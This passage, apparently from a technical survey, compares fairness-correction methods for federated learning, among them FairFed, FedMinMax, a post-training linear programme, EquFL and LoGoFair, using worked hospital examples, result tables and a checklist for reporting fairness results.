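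Differential privacy limits how sure an attacker can become that any given record was in the training data. With $\delta = 0$, an attacker who starts out 50% sure can end up at most 52% sure at a privacy budget of 0.1 and 73% sure at a budget of 1. At a budget of 10, the limit is above 99.99%. The same limit applies to everyone, but the risk below it can still be higher for one group than for another. Ferry and colleagues note that the budget often has to be very small to give useful protection, which reduces accuracy.

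Clipping can also undo most of a fairness correction. Suppose the training data contain 900 men and 100 women, and the hospitals give each woman nine times the weight so that both sexes count equally. If every patient's gradient has length 0.8, a woman's weighted gradient has length 7.2. A clipping limit of 1 shortens hers to 1 and leaves a man's at 0.8, so she counts only 1.25 times as much as he does. The hospitals could apply the weights after clipping instead, but then one woman could change the sum by 9, and they would need nine times as much noise to keep the same privacy guarantee.

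## Using the measured gaps to correct the model, and the cost in accuracy

The parties can act on a measured gap by giving women's records more weight, changing how much each party counts in the average, penalising the gap during training, or adjusting the trained model's decisions without changing the model itself. In experiments, these methods usually reduce gaps but lower accuracy by roughly 0.5 to 6 percentage points. A method can also close a gap only by making the model worse for the group it used to serve better.

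### FairFed: changing each party's weight

In FairFed, the method of Ezzeldin and colleagues, each party first reduces bias on its own data, for instance by reweighting its records. The server then changes how much each party's model counts in the average. Let $F$ be the global gap and $F_k$ the local gap at party $k$, both with their signs. In each round the server computes

$$\Delta_k = |F_k - F|, \qquad \omega_k \leftarrow \omega_k - \beta \left( \Delta_k - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta_i \right),$$

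where $\omega_k$ is the party's weight, $K$ is the number of parties and $\beta$ sets how fast the weights move. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Take the three hospitals whose network gap was 28.5 points against women, and suppose they start with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The local gap is −0.10 at hospital 1 and zero at hospital 2. Hospital 3's local gap is undefined, so FairFed uses its accuracy-based substitute, say 0.04. With $\beta = 1$, one step gives:

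| Hospital | Old weight | Mismatch $\Delta_k$ | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.185 | −0.015 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.285 | −0.115 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.040 | +0.130 | 0.330 |

The rule gives more weight to parties whose local gap resembles the global one, on the theory that their local corrections will also help the network. In this example, however, Hospital 2 loses over a third of its weight even though it treats the sexes equally, and Hospital 3 gains the most only because its accuracy is close to the average. If every party had the same gap as the network, the weights would never change, and only the local corrections could reduce the gap.

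### FedGFT: a penalty on the global gap

Wang and colleagues' method, FedGFT, puts the global gap itself into the training objective. It relies on the fact that the gap is a sum of components, $m = \sum_k m_k$, one from each party. With a squared penalty, for example, the network minimises

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} L_k(w) + \lambda\, m(w)^2 ,$$

where $L_k$ is the average error on party $k$'s training data and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The server obtains $m$ as a secure sum and sends it to everyone. Party $k$ then trains on

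$$L_k(w) + 2 \lambda\, m\, \frac{n}{n_k}\, m_k(w),$$

treating $m$ as fixed for that round. The average of the parties' first steps is then a step on the whole objective, although no party has seen another's data. Because a count of flagged patients changes in jumps, training uses the model's average scores in place of the counts.

At the three hospitals $m$ is −0.285, so each hospital can lower its objective by raising its own component, either by detecting more of its women with glaucoma or fewer of its men with it. Hospital 2 already detects 90% of both groups, so a penalty on local gaps would not affect it. FedGFT pushes it to favour women, which creates a gap at that hospital to help close the gap across the network.

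The penalty is the same whether the network closes the gap by finding about 28 more of the 44 women it misses or by missing about 31 more men. Only the error term $L_k$ makes the first option preferable.

### FedMinMax: training for the worst-off group

Instead of shrinking a gap, training can aim to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, propose an algorithm for this called FedMinMax. If $r_a(w)$ is the average loss of group $a$ over the whole network, the goal is

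$$\min_w \max_a \; r_a(w) .$$

1. The server gives each group an importance $\mu_a$, which starts at the group's share of all records, $\rho_a$. It sends the parties the model and the group weights $\mu_a / \rho_a$.
2. Each party takes one training step on all its records, multiplying each person's loss by their group's weight.
3. It returns the new model and the average loss of each group it has.
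4. The server averages the models, combines the losses for each group, and raises the importance of groups with high loss: $\mu \leftarrow \Pi(\mu + \eta\, r)$. The projection $\Pi$ finds the nearest set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

Suppose women's records are 20% of the data, and the model's loss is 0.6 on women and 0.3 on men. With $\eta = 0.5$, the importances rise from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.95, and the projection reduces them to 0.275 and 0.725. In the next round, each woman's record has a weight of 1.375 and each man's has a weight of about 0.91.

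A party with no women adds nothing to the women's loss, so there are no undefined rates. Papadaki and colleagues prove that the algorithm yields the same model as training on the pooled data, given the same starting weights and step sizes. The proof assumes that each party takes only one step per round, which requires many more rounds of communication than usual.

The method also assumes that each group's data look alike at every party. If one clinic has an old camera and another a new one, the model could work badly for women at the first clinic even though women's average loss across the clinics is low. One possible remedy is to give every group at every party its own importance, but this raised the worst group's loss when Papadaki and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 photographs, with the ten kinds of object as the groups. With 40 parties that each had some of every kind, the loss was 0.381,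 compared with 0.351 when each group had a single importance. With ten parties it was 0.358, compared with 0.352. The separate importances are evidently unreliable when the local groups are small.

On the Adult dataset, Papadaki and colleagues define groups by both sex and income. The error rate for women earning over $50,000 is a false negative rate, so the method works on the same errors as equalised odds without requiring them to be equal. Papadaki and colleagues consider this a strength because the method makes one group worse off only if that helps the worst-off group. However, the model may still exceed a regulator's limit on the gap.

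### A linear programme after training

Duan and colleagues leave training alone and correct the finished model's decisions.

1. The parties train a shared model by federated averaging.
2. For each sex and each true diagnosis, every party counts its patients and how many of them the model diagnosed correctly. It sends these numbers to the server as shares of its patients.
3. The server chooses target rates. Let $z_{a,k}^y$ be the share of patients with diagnosis $y$, in group $a$ at party $k$, whom the corrected model should diagnose correctly. The server solves

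$$\max_z \sum_{a,k,y} p_{a,k}^y\, z_{a,k}^y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left| z_{1,k}^y - z_{0,k}^y \right| \le \epsilon_k, \quad \left| \sum_k \left( q_{1,k}^y z_{1,k}^y - q_{0,k}^y z_{0,k}^y \right) \right| \le \epsilon_0$$

for every party and diagnosis. Here $p_{a,k}^y$ is the share of all patients in that cell, so the sum is the network's accuracy. The weight $q_{a,k}^y$ is the share of group $a$'s patients with diagnosis $y$ who are at party $k$. A further constraint keeps the rates within reach of step 4.

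4. Each party reaches its target rates by chance. For each patient it uses the model's answer with some probability, and otherwise gives a fixed answer drawn at random.

Suppose a single hospital has 1,000 women, 300 with glaucoma, and 1,000 men, 600 with glaucoma. The model catches 70% of the women with the disease and 80% of the men, and correctly clears 84% of healthy women and 90% of healthy men. If the limit on the gap is zero, the programme lowers the men's rates to the women's. The hospital uses the model's answer for 77% of men and, regardless of their images, tells another 15% they are healthy and the remaining 8% they have glaucoma. Overall accuracy falls from 81.9% to 77.7%, and women's diagnoses do not improve.

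Two identical men can also get different diagnoses because of the random answers. The programme cannot move the model's threshold, though moving it might have helped the women. *FedFACT* argues that the programme therefore does not reach the best possible balance between accuracy and fairness.

Duan and colleagues tested local and global fairness limits separately and together, setting each active limit to 0.01. In one test, the model predicted whether people had public health insurance. The parties were the 50 US states, the attribute was race, and the fairness criterion was equal opportunity. In another, the model classified skin images into four diagnoses, with five age groups as the parties and sex as the attribute. Here they compared how often the model recognised each diagnosis for each sex.

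| Data | Limits | Accuracy | Global gap | Average local gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | None | 77.8% | 0.062 | 0.103 |
| Insurance | Global | 76.6% | 0.001 | 0.163 |
| Insurance | Local | 76.5% | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| Insurance | Both | 76.4% | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| Skin images | None | 75.4% | 0.198 | 0.421 |
| Skin images | Global | 74.9% | 0.048 | 0.241 |
| Skin images | Local | 69.5% | 0.161 | 0.116 |
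| Skin images | Both | 69.4% | 0.056 | 0.113 |

On the insurance data, the global limit alone nearly eliminated the global gap but increased the average local gap by more than half. On the skin images, the global limit lowered accuracy by half a point and the local limits lowered it by about six, yet the local gaps stayed far above 0.01. The programme enforces its limits on the counts it receives, and when each cell has few patients, new patients can differ a good deal from those counted.

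Privacy noise on those counts similarly weakens the correction. On the Adult dataset, a privacy budget of 0.05 raised the global gap from 0.015 to 0.072 but left accuracy at about 81.5%.

### EquFL: a correction from the server

Yu and colleagues ask nothing extra of the parties. In EquFL, the server saves the shared models from the first half of training. It then invents 1,000 synthetic records, adjusting them until training on them moves one saved model close to a later one. In every remaining round it calculates a fairness loss on these records and adds its gradient, $g_0$, to the parties' combined update $\bar{g}$:

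$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \left( \gamma_t\, g_0 + \bar{g} \right) .$$

On the census data from 51 parties, the demographic parity gap for income by sex fell from 0.093 to 0.027 and the equalised odds gap from 0.061 to 0.034. For income by race, the same gaps fell only from 0.208 to 0.186 and from 0.340 to 0.298. The paper's text attributes the large reductions to race, but its table lists them under sex. With FairFed, the demographic parity gap by sex was 0.084. With a baseline named "Uniform", presumably random noise, it was 0.063, but the gap by race became much larger.

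Yu and colleagues prove that EquFL converges to the best model that federated averaging can reach, and present this as evidence that accuracy does not suffer. But under the theorem's assumptions there is only one such model, so EquFL would also end up with the same gap as federated averaging. Only the experiments show that EquFL narrows the gap, and they kept the correction strength $\gamma_t$ at 1, whereas the theorem requires it to shrink towards zero.

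The synthetic records get their sensitive attribute from the model's input features. A glaucoma model that takes only retinal images has no such feature, so the server would have no synthetic women and men to compare. For demographic parity, the fairness loss compares the groups' average errors instead of their selection rates. A model can have equal average errors across groups but very different selection rates. A network that uses EquFL would still need real counts to find out whether it had worked.

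### The best accuracy the limits allow

Hamman and Dutta asked how much accuracy any model must give up, whatever the method. They keep the true distribution $P$ of the sensitive attribute $A$, party $K$ and label $Y$ fixed, and search over every possible way of assigning predictions:

$$\min_Q \Pr_Q[\hat{Y} \ne Y] \quad \text{subject to} \quad I_Q(A; \hat{Y}) \le \epsilon_g, \quad I_Q(A; \hat{Y} \mid K) \le \epsilon_l, \quad Q(A, K, Y) = P(A, K, Y) .$$

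One limit applies to the global disparity and the other to the local disparity, both measured in bits. The error is linear in $Q$, and both disparities are convex in $Q$ because the distribution of people over groups and parties does not change. The problem is therefore convex, so a standard solver can find the true optimum. Solving it for many pairs of limits traces a frontier that shows the best achievable accuracy for each pair.

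The frontiers depend on how the data are split among the parties. When every party has the same mix of people, both limits restrict the same disparity, and accuracy falls as either one tightens. When some parties hold mostly women's data and others mostly men's, accuracy depends mainly on the global limit. When the parties have opposite disparities that cancel out, accuracy depends mainly on the local limit.

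An example with the limits set to zero shows how much accuracy is lost. Each row covers two hospitals of equal size and gives the highest accuracy possible under demographic parity.

| Patients | No global gap | No local gaps | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half women at both; 60% of men and 30% of women ill | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Half women at both; 60% of men and 30% of women ill at one, the reverse at the other | 100% | 85% | 85% |
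| 90% women at one, where 20% of each sex are ill; 90% men at the other, where 80% are | 76% | 100% | 70% |

In the first row, a perfect model would flag 60% of men and 30% of women. Making the rates equal requires wrong answers for the equivalent of 30% of one sex, or 15% of all patients. In the third row, a perfect model has no local gaps but a global gap of 48 points. Closing the global gap lowers accuracy by 24 points if local gaps are allowed. If local gaps are not allowed, both hospitals must flag the same share of their patients, even though one has four times as much disease, and accuracy falls by 30 points.

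These figures are upper bounds, because the search includes perfect prediction and ignores how well the features can predict the outcome. For equalised odds the bound is always 100%, since a perfect model satisfies that criterion. To get a useful frontier for equalised odds, the parties have to restrict the search to predictors they could build, as the linear programme does.

In real models, the loss of accuracy similarly depends on how the data is divided among the parties. Duan and colleagues redistributed the skin images so that women made up 40% of every party's images, then between 20% and 60%, then between 10% and 90%. Tightening both the local and global limits from 0.3 to 0.05 reduced accuracy by 5.5%, 7.9% and 8.1% of its initial value, respectively. With the local limit already at 0.05, tightening the global limit did not reduce accuracy in the first division but reduced it by 2.5%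 in the last.

### LoGoFair, FedFACT and pFedFair on census data

Three methods from 2025 try to get close to the best trade-off. *LoGoFair* adjusts a finished model's threshold for each group at each party. For demographic parity between men ($a = 1$) and women ($a = -1$), its theorem reduces to flagging everyone whose predicted probability is at least

$$t_{a,k} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a}{2} \left( \frac{\lambda}{p_a} + \frac{\mu_k}{p_{a,k}} \right) ,$$

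where $p_a$ is the group's share of the network and $p_{a,k}$ is the share of the network who are in that group at party $k$. The parties set $\lambda$ together to control the global gap, and each party sets its own $\mu_k$ to control its local gap. If half the network are men and $\lambda = 0.05$, the thresholds are 0.55 for men and 0.45 for women. A party with a tenth of the network in each group and $\mu_k = 0.01$ would move them to 0.60 and 0.40.

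*FedFACT* extends this approach to more than two outcomes. It also has a version for use during training, in which each party combines a shared model with its own and changes how heavily each kind of mistake counts. *pFedFair* trains the shared model for accuracy alone. Each party then fits a personal model that stays close to the shared one but is penalized for its local gap.

All three papers tested demographic parity on Adult with five parties, but they didn't all divide the data the same way. *LoGoFair* and *FedFACT* drew each party's mix of groups from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions, with its parameter set to 0.5. *pFedFair* gave one party mostly men and the other four mostly women, so its figures can't be compared with those from the other two papers.

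| Division | Method | Accuracy | Global gap | Worst local gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LoGoFair*, random | Federated averaging | 83.8% | 0.176 | 0.192 |
| | FairFed | 80.8% | 0.096 | 0.142 |
| | LoGoFair, both limits | 82.1% | 0.020 | 0.049 |
| *FedFACT*, random | Federated averaging | 84.5% | 0.177 | 0.231 |
| | FairFed | 80.7% | 0.098 | 0.143 |
| | Duan and colleagues' programme | 81.1% | 0.026 | 0.059 |
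| | FedFACT after training, both limits | 82.7% | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| *pFedFair*, one party mostly men | Federated averaging | 86.8% | Not reported | 0.155 |
| | Shared model with a local penalty | 85.4% | Not reported | 0.052 |
| | pFedFair | 86.3% | Not reported | 0.018 |

The accuracies in the last three rows are averages over the parties. The gaps in those rows are half the published values because the paper's formula counts the same difference twice, once for positive predictions and once for negative ones.

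In both random divisions, FairFed lost more accuracy than the newer methods and left larger gaps. FedFACT's lead over the linear programme is less secure, because in a second division, where the link between group and income varied from party to party, FedFACT was only slightly more accurate (81.3% against 81.0%), though its gaps were still smaller.

Limiting only one gap again leaves much of the other. LoGoFair had a worst local gap of 0.089 with only a global limit, and a global gap of 0.047 with only local limits. Adding the second limit lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Both papers set their limits to 0.01, and the worst local gap exceeded that in every row.

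The party with mostly men gains the most from pFedFair. The shared model with a penalty was 81.9% accurate for this party, no better than a fair model the party could train alone, and its gap was nearly three times as large. With pFedFair, accuracy was 84.7% and the gap was slightly smaller than with the party's own model. Without a global figure, however, nobody can tell whether five locally fair models treat women and men equally across the network.

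The three methods cannot be ranked because *FedFACT* and *pFedFair* did not compare their methods with each other or with LoGoFair.

### What artificial federations can establish

These results give little indication of how much accuracy a real hospital network would lose by correcting its model, because most of the parties were artificial. Duan and colleagues divided Adult into people with and without a PhD. In the version of Adult that *pFedFair* used, 70% of the people are women, compared with a third in the original. In its face-image tests, models predict whether a celebrity is smiling and what ethnicity a person has. The divisions by US state are more natural, but they use survey records rather than the files of 50 insurers.

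Small test sets add to the problem. The COMPAS test set in *pFedFair* has 600 people. If they are divided evenly among the five parties, each party has about 17 people from its smaller group. Changing one decision then moves that group's selection rate by about six percentage points, so differences of a few points between methods mean little at that size.

Taik and colleagues found data from the intended field in fewer than 10% of the papers they reviewed. They argue that a more fundamental problem is that researchers optimise narrow measures of the system without asking who suffers which harm, and at what stage. A paper may cite hospitals as its motivation, simulate parties from photographs, and report a smaller gap that corresponds to no identifiable harm. Taik and colleagues want researchers to identify concrete harms and the people exposed to them before choosing a fairness definition.

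The glaucoma example supports them. An equalised odds gap of ten points looks the same whether it comes from missed cases, which can lead to patients losing their sight, or from false alarms, which lead to another test. And if the cause is an old camera, every method here would still change the model or its decisions rather than the camera.

Researchers who use artificial divisions can reasonably reply that the parties in a real federation differ in many ways at once. Hamman and Dutta could attribute a gap to its source because they had set up that source themselves. Duan and colleagues changed only the share of women at each party, so they could link the extra loss of accuracy to that change. A study of five real hospitals would mix that effect with the effects of different cameras, diagnoses and testing.

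That reply justifies using such experiments to explain why a method works or fails, but not to forecast the accuracy loss. Under both limits, the same linear programme lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on the insurance data, 3.5 on Adult and 6.0 on the skin images. A hospital network therefore has to measure the loss on its own patients, starting with an uncorrected model.

### What a report of results must state

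For others to check a claim that a correction worked, the report needs to include:

- The exact formula for the gap. Published "demographic parity" figures can differ by a factor of two for the same model.
- Whether the local figure is the average or the worst party's. Duan and colleagues report the average and *LoGoFair* the worst, and a global gap should accompany either.
- How the data came to be divided, with the number of people at each party by group and true label, as far as privacy allows. These counts show which gaps are undefined or mostly noise.
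- Each group's selection rate and error rates before and after the correction. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether women gained or men lost.
- The accuracy and gaps of the uncorrected model on the same division and the same test people.
- The limits that the method tried to enforce, next to the gaps it achieved on people it had not seen.
- The number of runs and how much the results varied between them.
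- Whether the corrected model needs each person's sensitive attribute when it makes a decision. LoGoFair and the linear programme do, and a bank that may not ask for race cannot use them to correct a racial gap.
- Any privacy budget, what it protects, and whether it covers the repeated measurements that the correction required.
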